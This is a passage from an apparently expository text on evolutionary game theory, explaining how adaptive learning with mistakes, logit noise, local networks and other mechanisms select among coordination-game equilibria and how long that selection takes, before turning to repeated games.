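Having more players per game can also complicate equilibrium selection, even with two actions. Maruta and Okada (2009) apply adaptive play with mistakes to coordination games in which *n* people choose between two actions. They find that having the larger basin of attraction guarantees that an equilibrium is stochastically stable only if the basin is also deep enough, and that some games have several stochastically stable equilibria. There are also positive results for larger games. For example, Kandori and Rob extended the mistake-counting analysis to coordination games with any number of actions, and to games where a player who chooses a higher action gives the others more reason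 to choose higher actions.

### A test that avoids the trees

The number of trees grows quickly with the number of conventions. With four conventions, each has 16 trees, and with ten, each has 100 million. A computer can find the tree that needs the fewest mistakes without listing them all, because this is a standard problem with fast solutions, but someone who wants to prove a result for a whole family of games needs a simpler criterion. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 2000) provides one that compares how hard a convention is to leave with how hard it is to reach.

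The radius *R* of a convention is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population out of its basin of attraction. The coradius *CR* is the smallest number of mistakes that is enough to reach the convention from any starting state. If *R* is greater than *CR*, the convention is the only stochastically stable one. The population leaves it with a probability of order ε^*R* and returns from any other state with a probability of at least order ε^*CR*, so when mistakes are rare, the population spends almost no time away from the convention.

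In the two-action game with 12 players, B has a radius of 8 and a coradius of 5, so it passes the test. In the three-action game, A has a radius of 5, because leaving it takes at least five mistakes, which lead to B. Its coradius is 4, the larger of the four mistakes needed to reach it from B and the two needed from C. A therefore passes too, and the test uses only these two numbers instead of comparing nine trees.

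Ellison also uses the test to generalise the two-by-two result. An equilibrium is ½-dominant if its action is the only best reply whenever at least half of the others play it, whatever the rest do. Among 12 people who count their own play, six mistakes are enough to establish such an equilibrium from any state, and leaving it takes at least seven, so *R* is greater than *CR*. In a symmetric two-by-two game, ½-dominance is the same as risk dominance, apart from ties. With more actions, it is much more demanding than winning every pairwise comparison. B fails it in the three-action game, because if half the population plays B and half plays C, the best reply is A.

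The plain coradius can exaggerate how hard a convention is to reach. Suppose it takes three mistakes to move from convention X to Y, and another three from Y to Z. Going back from Y to X takes four, leaving Z takes five, and no route that skips Y takes fewer mistakes. The coradius of Z is then 6, which is more than its radius of 5, so Z fails the test. But the six mistakes do not have to happen together. After the first three, the population settles at Y and can stay there indefinitely before three more people make mistakes. Ellison therefore counts the mistakes along a route and subtracts the radius of each convention it passes through on the way. Y has a radius of 3, so the modified coradius of Z is 6 − 3 = 3, and Z passes. The tree method also selects Z, with totals of 6 for Z, 8 for Y and 9 for X.

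Either version of the test requires finding the most probable routes, which can be laborious when many sequences of mistakes lead to the same place. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, treats this as a shortest-path problem. The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so if we define the length of each step as minus the logarithm of its probability, the most probable route is the shortest one. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, then finds it. Norman also restates Ellison's theorem in terms of these probabilities, so that it still applies when some mistakes are rarer than others. Besides its use in the test, the modified coradius bounds how fast the waiting time to reach a convention grows as ε shrinks.

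Passing the test is sufficient for a convention to be selected, but it isn't necessary. In a modified example, moving from X to Y takes three mistakes and moving back takes one. Reaching Z takes six mistakes from either of them, and leaving Z takes five to get to X and six to get to Y. The lowest tree totals are 6 for X, 7 for Z and 8 for Y, so X is stochastically stable. Yet X fails the test even with the modified coradius, because its radius is 3 and reaching it from Z takes five mistakes. The radius is small because it is easy to move from X to Y, but it doesn't reflect the fact that a population at Y soon returns to X.

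One remedy is to apply the test to X and Y together. Leaving the pair takes six mistakes and reaching it from Z takes five, so any stochastically stable convention must be X or Y. The test doesn't decide between them. *A ‘Dual’-Improved Shortcut to the Long Run* addresses such cases using the trees that require the fewest mistakes, and derives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. This condition can identify the stochastically stable set in cases where Ellison's test gives no answer or only rules out some conventions.

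## How the kind of mistake changes the result

The mistake counts favour B only if people are equally likely to make mistakes at either convention. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, let the mistake rate differ from state to state and found that mistakes then no longer narrow down the possible predictions. For any long-run distribution that the process has without mistakes, such as everyone playing A forever, a modeller can choose tiny mistake rates that produce almost the same distribution. Any strict equilibrium can therefore be the one that survives.

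### Two mistake rates in the running example

Suppose the 12 players make mistakes with probability ε on the B side, as before, but only with probability ε² on the A side. Leaving A still takes five mistakes, which now have a probability of order ε¹⁰. Leaving B takes eight, with a probability of order ε⁸. The resistance is therefore 10 for leaving A and 8 for leaving B, which makes A stochastically stable. At ε = 0.1, the group spends about 98% of its time on the A side, compared with 0.08% when the mistake rate is 0.1 on both sides.

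For selection to switch to A, the mistake rate there has to vanish like a higher power of ε, not just be somewhat lower. Halving the rate to ε/2 raises the A side's share at ε = 0.1 from 0.08% to 1.8%, but the share still shrinks to zero with ε because the exponents stay at 5 and 8. Ille's *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions* gives the power at which selection switches in a large population, which is the share of players who must make mistakes to leave B divided by the share who must do so to leave A, here 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. (With 12 players, rounding makes it 8/5 = 1.6.) If the A-side rate is a constant times exactly that power of ε, neither side's share vanishes, and changing the constant can produce any division of time between A and B.

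The theorem shows what some set of mistake rates could do, but not that people err at those rates. The usual reply is to derive the rates from a reason why people err. Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, suppose that people can reduce their mistakes at some cost, and so take the most care where a mistake would lose them the most. In the running example, a mistake loses 2 at A and 3 at B. People therefore make fewer mistakes at B, the opposite of what the ε² example needs, and B becomes even harder to leave. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) attributes this pattern to people's attention to losses rather than to the cost of control. If so, the pattern should also appear in simpler models where mistakes depend on losses.

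### Logit choice and potential games

The most common model of that kind is logit choice. If actions A and B currently have expected payoffs *u*(A) and *u*(B), a person who revises picks A with probability

e^(*u*(A)/η) / (e^(*u*(A)/η) + e^(*u*(B)/η)),

where η > 0 is the noise level. When η is large, the choice is close to a coin toss. When η is small, the person nearly always picks the better action, and the probability of a mistake that loses *d* is about e^(−*d*/η). If we write ε for e^(−1/η), this is ε^*d*, so the resistance of a mistake is simply the payoff it gives up.

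Logit choice can select an equilibrium even with two players. Under equally likely mistakes, the two-player chain spent a quarter of its time in each state. If one player at a time instead revises by logit choice, a player at (A, A) switches to B with probability 1/(1 + e^(2/η)), and a player who is alone in playing B switches back with probability e^(2/η)/(1 + e^(2/η)). For the flows between these states to balance, the pair must spend e^(2/η) times as long at (A, A) as at either mismatch. By the same argument, it spends e^(3/η) times as long at (B, B) as at either mismatch.

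| Noise level η | Time at (A, A) | Time at (B, B) | Time mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 68% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 99.3% | under 0.001% |

The calculation is short because the running example is a potential game. In a potential game, each combination of actions can be assigned a number, its potential, so that when one player switches, the potential changes by exactly what that player gains or loses. Here the potential is 2 at (A, A), 3 at (B, B) and 0 at a mismatch. If players revise one at a time by logit choice, each state's long-run share of time is proportional to e^(potential/η). The share of the state with the highest potential approaches 1 as η approaches 0.

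In a population of *N* people who each respond to the average of the others, the potentials of all the pairs add up to *N* when everyone plays A and 1.5*N* when everyone plays B. We can get the same gap of 0.5*N* by adding up the payoff people lose in escaping each equilibrium. The first person to leave B loses 3. Once a share *p* plays A, the next person to leave loses 3 − 5*p*, which reaches zero when *p* is 0.6. In a large population, the 0.6*N* people who have to switch lose 1.5 on average, for a total of 0.9*N*. Leaving A takes 0.4*N* people who lose 1 on average, for a total of 0.4*N*. If all mistakes are equally likely, only the number of mistakes matters, and the gap is 0.6*N* − 0.4*N* = 0.2*N*. Logit choice widens B's advantage because the mistakes needed to leave B also lose more payoff on average.

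Blume proved in 1993 that the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable under logit choice on any network of interactions, as Newton (2018) notes in *Building Stable Conventions*. This is because each link in the network contributes 2, 3 or 0 to the potential, and every link contributes the maximum when everyone plays B. Marcin Peski proved the corresponding result for equally likely mistakes in 2010.

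But many games have no potential. In the three-action game with C, suppose one player starts at A and the other at C. The first player switches to B and loses 7, the second switches to A and gains 6, the first returns to A and gains 2, and the second returns to C and loses 4. Both are back where they started, but their payoff changes add up to −3. If the game had a potential, the changes would add up to zero. For games without a potential, a modeller has to use resistances and trees instead.

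### How far modelling the cause restores prediction

Blume later extended his result beyond the logit formula. In a population whose members all meet one another, the risk-dominant convention is still selected whenever the probability of a mistake depends only on the size of the loss, a condition he called skew symmetry. Equally likely mistakes and logit choice both satisfy it. This answers Bergin and Lipman for a wide class of rules, but not when mistakes are more likely at one convention than at the other for reasons other than the size of the loss.

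*Adaptive Play by Idiosyncratic Agents* (Myatt and Wallace, 2002) shows how a population can switch conventions even if nobody makes mistakes. Each period, a newcomer replaces one person in the population. Newcomers see what the others are doing and play a best reply, but their payoffs include some random personal variation, which occasionally makes it worthwhile to go against the majority. As this variation shrinks, the risk-dominant convention survives if the payoffs from the two actions vary equally, but either convention can survive if they vary unequally.

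In the simplified running example, matching on A is worth 2 and matching on B is worth 3. With two players, one contrary choice is enough to end either convention, so only the probability of that choice matters. A survives if the standard deviation of B's payoff is more than 1.5 times that of A's. For larger populations, Myatt and Wallace take each step out of a convention, divide the loss at that step by the standard deviation of the noise there, square the result, and add up the squares. The convention with the larger sum survives. The squares come from the normal distribution, under which the chance of overcoming a loss *d* falls off like e raised to minus a multiple of *d*². In their example, the conventions are worth 3 and 2, with standard deviations in the ratio 2 to 0.75. Leaving the convention worth 2 takes fewer steps, but those steps are so much less likely that it survives.

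Games with two different roles cause further trouble, even if only losses matter. Suppose that a lone deviator from (A, A) loses 5 in the first role and 1 in the second, while a lone deviator from (B, B) loses 2 in either role. The products are 5 and 4, so (A, A) is risk-dominant. Ille's formulas for adaptive play multiply the share of mistakes needed by the resistance of each mistake:

| Resistance of one mistake | Leaving (A, A) | Leaving (B, B) | Survivor |
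|---|---|---|---|
| 1, whatever the loss | 1/3 | 2/7 | A |
| The loss (logit) | 5/7 | 4/7 | A |
| The loss squared (normal noise) | 5/7 | 8/7 | B |

Squaring leaves a loss of 1 unchanged and turns a loss of 2 into 4. People in the second role can therefore still abandon A at a small loss, while abandoning B now brings a large loss for everyone. So in this game, the answer depends on how much rarer mistakes become as the losses from them grow.

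All of these results also assume that the noise shrinks to zero. Ille doubts that it does, since someone with almost nothing to lose may deviate often. He argues that if mistakes stay frequent and the two basins are of similar size, the population hovers around a mixture and no convention forms. In Myatt and Wallace's example with 30 players, enough noise removes one of the conventions. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1.25, the long-run distribution has a peak near each convention. At 2.25, only one peak remains, where almost 90% of players choose the risk-dominant action.

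### Intentional deviation

In the models so far, nobody breaks a convention in the hope of changing it. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, think people often do, and give seating on segregated buses in the American South as an example. In their model, members of a poor class and a rich class meet in pairs, and both get nothing unless they agree on a contract. Suppose the equal contract pays 3 to each side, and the unequal one pays 1 to the poor side and 4 to the rich side. The unequal contract is also inefficient, because it pays 5 in total and the equal one pays 6.

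If the classes are the same size and all mistakes are equally likely, the equal contract survives. A quarter of the rich have to offer equal terms by mistake before the poor start asking for them, because a poor person then expects ¼ × 3 from asking and ¾ × 1 from not asking. Moving from the equal contract to the unequal one takes mistakes by 3/7 of the poor. In both directions, the class that loses from the change causes it by accident. Hwang and colleagues find this historically implausible, because the people who challenged unequal conventions were mostly those who suffered under them.

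They therefore assume that people err towards the contract their own class prefers with probability ε, and towards the other with probability ε^ι. The exponent ι measures how intentional the mistakes are. At ι = 1, mistakes in either direction are equally likely. When ι is very large, only the poor can end the unequal contract, and 4/7 of them must demand equal terms at about the same time. Only the rich can end the equal contract, which takes 3/4 of them. If there are as many rich people as poor, the equal contract still survives. But if there are 100 rich people and 200 poor people, ending the unequal contract takes 115 of the poor, while ending the equal one takes 75 of the rich. The unequal contract then survives, although it is worth less in total and is not risk-dominant.

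With these payoffs, the result holds once the poor outnumber the rich by more than about 1.31 to 1 and ι is above 3. If ι is lower, accidental generosity by the rich ends the unequal contract more easily. When people deviate independently, 4/7 of a large group are less likely to deviate together by chance than 4/7 of a small one, so the result does not depend on free-riding. Hwang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for networks in which the poor deal mostly with local partners and the rich have wider contacts.

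This result depends heavily on the assumption that acts of defiance are independent. Hwang and colleagues concede that in reality they are probably at least weakly correlated. A union that can call out all its members at once does not have to wait for enough of them to act at the same time by chance, so a large membership may be an advantage.

When players' interests agree, intentional mistakes favour the efficient equilibrium. Everyone in the running example prefers A, so people err from B to A at rate ε and from A to B at rate ε^ι. With ι = 2, these are the rates at which A survived among the 12 players. Intentional mistakes are therefore a plausible cause of those unequal rates, and subjects in laboratory coordination games do err more often towards the outcome they prefer.

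### Coalitional deviation

A person who deviates alone in the hope of change still loses at first. Newton (2008), in *Coalitional stochastic stability*, avoids this loss by letting people switch together, provided nobody in the group ends up worse off. Two players at (B, B) who move jointly to A go from 3 to 5 immediately, and no pair would agree to move back. Newton assumes that such agreements are rare, but far more common than unprofitable individual mistakes. Under this assumption, he proves that in a game with two players, two actions and two strict equilibria, an equilibrium that is better for both players survives. If neither is better for both, risk dominance determines which one survives.

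He also works out how common agreed joint moves have to be for A to survive. Individual mistakes have probability ε, and joint moves have probability ε^λ. In adaptive play, leaving B takes joint moves in 60% of a sample, and leaving A takes mistakes in 40%, so A survives only if 0.6λ < 0.4, or λ < 2/3. If a joint move is only as likely as one person's mistake (λ = 1), B stays in place. If mistakes happen once in 1,000 rounds, joint moves have to happen more than about once in 100.

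With three players, agreements can leave everyone worse off. Newton gives a game with one equilibrium worth 4 to each player and another worth 3 to each. From the better equilibrium, two players can switch together and get 5 each, which leaves the third with 0. The third player's best reply is to switch too, and all three end up with 3. They can return to the better equilibrium only if all three agree to switch back at once. Newton assumes that agreements among three are much rarer than agreements between two, so the worse equilibrium is selected.

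### Learners who are not neutral towards risk

*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) keeps the standard models of mistakes but changes how learners judge which action is best. They value an uncertain payoff *R* at (1/β) ln E[e^(β*R*)], where E is the average over possible outcomes. A positive β gives extra weight to good outcomes, which makes the learner risk-seeking, while a negative β gives extra weight to bad ones. As β approaches zero, the value approaches the ordinary average payoff.

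In the running example, B always pays 3, so it is worth 3 to every learner. When others are equally likely to play A or B, A is worth 2.5 to a neutral learner, who prefers B, and 3.10 to a risk-seeking learner with β = 0.2, who prefers A. A learner plays A if the share of others playing it is above (e^(3β) − 1)/(e^(5β) − 1). This threshold is 0.6 for neutral learners, about 0.48 at β = 0.2 and about 0.85 at β = −0.5. If all mistakes are equally likely and the population is large, A is selected when the threshold is below one half, which requires β above about 0.16. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that under logit choice, too, enough risk-seeking favours the equilibrium with the higher payoff, and enough risk aversion favours the one with the better worst case.

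A population whose members differ in their attitudes to risk may not settle on a common convention. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) studies a game in which two players get 4 each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the A player gets 0 and the B player gets 3. Of 100 people, 30 are strongly risk-seeking and play A if more than 2% of the population does. The other 70 are risk-averse and play A only if more than 88% does. If the first group plays A and the second plays B, the share playing A is 30%, which is between the two thresholds, so nobody wants to switch.

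This split takes few mistakes to reach and many to leave. Reaching it takes 3 mistakes if everyone starts at B and 13 if everyone starts at A. Moving from the split to everyone playing B takes 28, and moving to everyone playing A takes 58. The lowest tree totals are 16 for the split, 41 for B and 61 for A, so the population spends nearly all its time split. The average payoff is then 1.97, compared with 2 if everyone played B and 4 if everyone played A. In large populations, a split can be the only stochastically stable outcome only if the two groups' thresholds are more than one half apart and each group is large enough.

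Mohammadi and colleagues then ask whether a planner could bring about A by making some people more risk-seeking. The planner starts with 100 neutral people in the same game, for whom B survives, and raises β to 2 for some of them. In the large-population approximation, changing fewer than about 4% of them does not affect which convention survives. Changing between 4% and a third produces a split, and the average payoff falls below its level before the intervention. Changing more than a third, which means at least 34 of the 100 people, makes A survive. Making those people even more risk-seeking does not reduce the number needed.

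### What survives when people err in different ways

A real population probably contains several of these kinds of people. Newton's 2018 paper handles such mixtures with a condition that Peski introduced. The condition compares any two states where everyone who plays A in the first plays B in the second. A choice rule leans towards B if, in every such comparison, moves from B to A in the first state have at least as high a resistance as the corresponding moves from A to B in the second. Peski proved that if the whole process leans towards B, then everyone playing B is stochastically stable. Newton proves that a process combining rules that lean towards B also leans towards B, whether one person alternates between rules or different people follow different ones, and whether they revise together or separately.

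If B is risk-dominant for everyone, a rule leans towards B whenever the resistance of a switch depends only on the person's own loss and never falls as that loss grows. Equally likely mistakes, logit choice and normal noise all meet this condition, so a population that mixes them keeps B among its stochastically stable states on any network. Showing this doesn't require counting mistakes or drawing trees.

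The guarantee does not extend to people who care about each other's payoffs. If both players in the running example count the other's payoff as much as their own, matching on A is worth 10, matching on B is worth 6 and a mismatch is worth 3. The threshold for playing A drops to 0.3, and A survives. The guarantee also does not cover people who imitate whoever earns most. The running example fails Newton's condition for imitators, which requires one action to have the higher payoff both when people match and when they don't. A has the higher payoff in a match, but B has the higher payoff in a mismatch.

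A prediction is much safer when those advantages coincide. In the version of the running example where B also yields 0 in a mismatch, A has the higher payoff and an equally good worst case. A is still selected under equally likely mistakes, logit choice, intentional deviation and agreements between pairs, and its threshold stays below one half whatever people's attitude to risk. Freely chosen mistake rates, as in Bergin and Lipman, can still overturn this result, and so can payoffs that vary much more at A than at B.

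## How long selection takes

A long-run prediction is of little use if it takes too long to come true. Suppose the 12 players, who all reply to what the whole group did last period, start at A. They leave A the first time at least five of them slip in the same period. If that happens with probability *q* in each period, they leave after 1/*q* periods on average. To leave B, at least eight must slip in the same period.

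| Mistake probability ε | Average periods to leave A | Average periods to leave B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 | 1,720 |
| 0.1 | 231 | 293,000 |
| 0.05 | 5,440 | 62 million |
| 0.01 | 13 million | 2 × 10¹³ |

If the group plays once a day at ε = 0.1, it leaves A after about eight months on average and then stays at B for about 800 years. At ε = 0.01, it takes nearly 37,000 years to leave A.

For small ε, the two waits are close to 1/(792ε⁵) and 1/(495ε⁸), so the wait grows exponentially with the number of mistakes required. Rarer mistakes therefore make selection sharper but slower. Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the long-run share of time spent at A more than a thousand times smaller, but a group that starts at A waits about 58,000 times as long to leave.

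Larger groups are slower still, because leaving A takes mistakes by about 40% of the members. At ε = 0.1, a group of 24 takes about 19,000 periods to leave A, and a group of 48 about 97 million. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines play in large populations where anyone can meet anyone. Kandori, Mailath and Rob had noticed this problem in their own model, and Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, repeats their example of the QWERTY keyboard. In that example, the keyboard has so many users that individuals switching independently are very unlikely to replace it in any reasonable time, even if a better layout exists.

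### Neighbours on a circle

Ellison's remedy was to let people meet only a few neighbours. Suppose the 12 players are in a circle, each responds to the two people beside them, and they revise their actions one at a time in random order. A player with one neighbour playing A and one playing B is equally likely to meet either, so the better reply is B, the risk-dominant action.

| The circle (the last player sits next to the first) | What has just happened |
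|---|---|
| AAAAAAAAAAAA | Everyone plays A |
| AAAAABAAAAAA | One player chooses B by mistake |
| AAAAABBAAAAA | A neighbour revises, sees one A and one B, and chooses B |
| AAAABBBAAAAA | The player at the other end of the block does the same |
| BBBBBBBBBBBB | The other nine have joined, one at a time |

If the first B player revises before either neighbour, they see two A's and switch back. But two times out of three, a neighbour revises first and switches to B. A block of two B's cannot shrink without another mistake, because each member has the other as a neighbour. If a round is 12 revisions, the circle takes about 19 rounds to go from all A to all B at ε = 0.01, ignoring further mistakes. If the same players revised one at a time but responded to the whole group, leaving A would take about 2.8 million rounds.

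Making the circle larger doesn't lengthen the wait, since mistakes start new blocks in many places at once. At ε = 0.01, about 90% of the players on a very large circle have moved to B after roughly 20 rounds. Weidenholzer shows that when players respond to *k* neighbours on each side, *k* adjacent players choosing B by mistake are enough to start the spread, so the wait is at most of order ε^(−*k*), however many players there are. Leaving B is hard because any surviving block of *k* + 1 B players can rebuild the convention. With one neighbour on each side, at least half the players have to make mistakes before the circle can leave B.

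The spread from small blocks also weakens Bergin and Lipman's objection that unequal mistake rates can select any strict equilibrium. When the 12 players erred with probability ε² at A and ε at B, the mixed group stayed at A. On the circle, B survives because leaving A takes one mistake, with a resistance of 2, while leaving B takes at least six mistakes, with a total resistance of at least 6. Weidenholzer credits the general argument to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi. It works for large populations because the number of mistakes needed to leave B grows with the population, while the number needed to reach B does not.

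With two actions, the circle and the mixed group select the same one, but Weidenholzer shows that with three they can differ. In the earlier three-action game, A survived in the mixed group of 12, but B survives on a large circle where each player has two neighbours. A player between an A and a B gets 6 in total from playing B and 5 from playing A, so a single mistaken B can spread through a population playing A. Mistaken C's still lead some B players to switch to A, as they did in the mixed group, but these new A players soon have B neighbours and switch back.

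### Step-by-step evolution

On a circle, one mistake can start a transition that ordinary best replies complete. In other settings, a transition may need many mistakes but allow the population to pause between them. Ellison argued in 2000 that evolution is much faster when it can take small steps between intermediate stable states. Weidenholzer repeats Ellison's example of a mouse that evolves into a bat through two mutations, the first of which gives it a flap of skin. Suppose each mutation has probability 0.01 per generation. If the creature with the flap cannot survive, both mutations must occur together, which takes about 10,000 generations. If it can survive, each mutation takes about 100 generations, for a total of about 200.

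Pausing at Y saves even more time on the earlier route from convention X to Z, where each of the two stages requires three mistakes. At ε = 0.01, the population waits on the order of a million periods at each stage, whereas six simultaneous mistakes would take on the order of a trillion.

A grid in which everyone has four neighbours works this way too. In the running example, a player on the grid chooses B only if at least two neighbours do, so a single mistaken B doesn't spread. But if two diagonal neighbours both choose B by mistake, the two players who complete the square each see two B's and may also choose B. The square then persists but doesn't grow until a player next to one of its sides chooses B by mistake. Anyone adjacent to both that player and the square now sees two B's and follows. B continues to spread through single mistakes, which can be any length of time apart. The hardest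 stage is forming the first square, which takes two mistakes, so the wait is of order ε^(−2) whatever the size of the grid.

### The shape of the network

Real networks are rarely circles or grids. In *The spread of innovations in social networks*, Montanari and Saberi (2010) asked which networks help a new behaviour to spread when people choose it strategically. In a related paper, *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, they report that play converges slowly on well-connected networks, such as random ones, and fast on poorly connected networks of low dimension.

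Unlike B, diseases spread fastest through well-connected networks. One contact is enough to pass on an infection, but a player gains from switching to B only if enough contacts already play it. Early adopters who mostly know each other can keep playing B, whereas those with many outside contacts soon find that most of their contacts play A, and switch back.

In Montanari and Saberi's result, "fast" refers to whether the wait grows with the size of the network. The wait itself is extremely long in either case. As Kreindler and Young (2011) point out in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, Montanari and Saberi let the noise shrink to zero, so even the first person to try B takes a very long time to appear.

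Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, keep the mistake rate fixed and define fast convergence by two requirements. A population must reach the predicted outcome in a time that does not grow with its size, and once there, it must become ever less likely to leave within any fixed period as the population grows. They apply this to a circle where each person responds to two neighbours and two people drawn at random from the whole population. As on the grid, B is the best reply if at least two of the four play it. Without mistakes, small blocks of B players shrink, since a player at the edge has only one B neighbour and probably sees two A's in the random draws. Yet Ellison and colleagues prove that convergence is fast when the mistake rate is above 6.5%, because new B players then appear often enough to make up for the losses at the edges.

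### When noise is not tiny

Kreindler and Young show that selection can be fast without local interaction if people use logit choice and the noise is large enough. In the running example, suppose a very large population starts at A, and the noise is such that a person who revises chooses B 10% of the time when everyone else plays A. Once 10% of the population has moved to B, B's disadvantage is smaller, so 16% of those who revise choose it. When 20% play B, 25% choose it, and at 40% the two actions are equally good. The share playing B therefore keeps rising, and it reaches 90% after about 11 revisions per person, regardless of the population's size.

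If people who revise initially have a 5% chance of choosing B, B's share stops rising at just under 10% of the population, because at that point those who revise choose B no more often than that. The share can then rise further only through a rare coincidence, and the wait for one grows exponentially with the population. In this game, selection is fast only if the initial error rate is above about 6%. Kreindler and Young prove that above about 12%, selection is fast however slight B's advantage in risk dominance, while at lower error rates B needs a larger advantage. In games where selection is fast at an initial error rate of about 5%, they find that it takes 20 to 50 revisions per person.

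This snowballing depends on mistakes becoming more common as the payoff lost by making them falls. If every mistake had a probability of 10% regardless of the lost payoff, the share playing B would stop rising at 10%. Fast selection is also less complete, since at an initial error rate of 10% about one person in twenty still plays A at the end.

*Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks* (Kreindler and Young, 2014) derives limits on the waiting time that hold for any network size and structure, if the gain from switching is high enough and people's responses are noisy enough. The proof covers regular networks, in which everyone has the same number of contacts. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (2020) extends the result to networks where some people have many more contacts than others, where influence may run in only one direction, and where several innovations compete.

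Learning is relatively fast in coordination games. Arieli and Young note in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* that learning rules designed to find a Nash equilibrium in general games are usually very slow, because players repeatedly search the whole space of strategies. Potential games, which include the two-action running example, are an important exception.

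### Learners who muddle through

In most of the models so far, people nearly always choose the best reply and occasionally slip. Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, make the learning itself unreliable. From time to time, a person compares her recent payoff, which depends partly on luck, with a fixed aspiration. If the payoff falls short, she gives up her action and usually copies somebody chosen at random, but with a small probability she mutates and takes up the action that this person is *not* playing.

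Leaving a convention takes one mutation, because copying can't bring back an action that nobody uses. After that, bad luck and imitation can carry the population out of the basin without further mutations. Binmore and Samuelson give an example with 100 people and a mutation rate of 0.001, where the risk-dominant action becomes the best reply once a third of a person's opponents play it. The expected wait is about 1.7 × 10⁷² periods in the model of Mailath and colleagues and about 300,000 with muddlers. The wait with muddlers still grows with population size, because larger populations are less likely to drift all the way across a basin.

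Muddling can also change which equilibrium survives. When best-replying players cross a basin by simultaneous mistakes, only its width matters. Muddlers cross one person at a time, against a pull back toward the old equilibrium, so the strength of that pull at each point matters too. In a large population, the surviving action is the one with the lower log probability of being given up, averaged over every possible share of people playing A.

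In the running example, suppose the chance of giving up an action falls in a straight line as its payoff rises, from 100% at a payoff of 0 to 41% at 3 and 2% at 5. The average logarithm of this chance is −0.92 for A and −0.89 for B, so A survives although B is risk-dominant. When nearly everyone plays A, A players almost never give it up, while any B players who appear soon give up B. Now suppose people are harder to please and give up 50% of the time at a payoff of 3 and 17% at 5. The averages become −0.64 for A and −0.69 for B, so B survives. A modeller therefore has to know how likely people are to give up an action at each payoff, not only which action is the better reply.

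### Moving to a better convention

In the models so far, a player surrounded by people at B could not leave them. Oechssler (1993), in *Competition Among Conventions*, lets people move between towns and assumes that each possible convention already exists in one of them. Anyone who gets the chance to revise picks the best combination of town and action. In the running example, people in the B town earn 3 and can see that those in the A town earn 5, so they move there and play A. This requires no mistakes and takes only as long as people wait for their chances to move. Oechssler's example is the growth of the European free-trade area, as countries left protectionism to join it.

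Much depends on the assumption that someone already plays A somewhere. Weidenholzer describes a model by Ely that doesn't require this. Everyone may start by playing B in one of two places, with the other empty. If one person moves to the empty place and plays A by mistake, the rest would earn 5 by following, so a single mistake is enough to bring about the efficient convention. Reversing that convention requires about 40% of the population to make mistakes.

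Limits on movement can prevent this. In a version by Anwar, each place has a limited capacity. Suppose 200 people with the running example's payoffs share two places. If each place can hold more than 120 people, the population spends most of the long run with A in one place, which is full, and B in the other. If the capacity is below 120, both places end up at B. A smaller capacity keeps more people in the place with B and leaves fewer in the place with A, so it takes more mistakes to establish A where people play B and fewer to destroy it where they play A.

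People may also choose their partners directly, with a deduction from their payoff for each link. According to Weidenholzer, such models select the risk-dominant convention when the deduction is small. When it is large, two of the three models he compares select the payoff-dominant convention, and in the third either convention can survive.

### When the starting point is the better guide

The better prediction depends on how the number of periods of interest compares with the expected wait to leave the convention where the population starts. If the wait is much longer, the starting point is the better guide. Stochastic stability is the better guide if the population has time to reach the surviving convention several times over. Binmore and Samuelson call the first case the long run and the second the ultralong run.

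For the 12 players who start at A with ε = 0.1, the probability that they have never left is 65% after 100 periods and about 1% after 1,000. At ε = 0.01, it is still above 99.9% after 1,000 periods. The starting point therefore predicts the current convention well when mistakes are rare and everyone responds to a large group. Stochastic stability becomes useful sooner if people respond to a few neighbours who also know each other, if they often make mistakes that reduce their payoff only slightly, or if a transition can pause halfway. But each of these conditions can also change which convention survives, so the same model has to be used to calculate both the waiting time and the surviving convention.

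## Which self-enforcing agreement learning selects in repeated games

The learners in the models so far use past play to guess what others will do, but none of them cooperates today so that a partner will cooperate tomorrow. Firms, neighbours or the parts of a composite agent can do this if they expect to keep dealing with each other. They can reach a self-enforcing agreement, an equilibrium of the repeated game in which the threat of future punishment, rather than an outside court, makes each party comply. There are usually many such agreements, so repetition makes the selection problem harder.

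### How repetition multiplies equilibria

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect:

| Own action | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium in a single round is for both to defect. Each then gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Playing a known number of rounds doesn't change this, because the same reasoning applies to the last round, then to the one before it, and so on back to the first.

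Now suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ. Economists call δ the discount factor, because it also measures how much a player values the next round relative to the present one. The players no longer have a known last round to reason back from, and they can agree to cooperate until somebody defects and then to defect forever. Game theorists call this strategy grim. If δ is high enough, two grim players are in equilibrium. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone.

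Many other agreements are possible. Suppose both players cooperate in two rounds out of three, and in the third round player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates. Player 1 averages 3.67 per round and player 2 averages 2. A patient player 2 accepts this if refusing would lead to mutual defection from then on, which yields only 1 per round. The same agreement is possible with the roles reversed.

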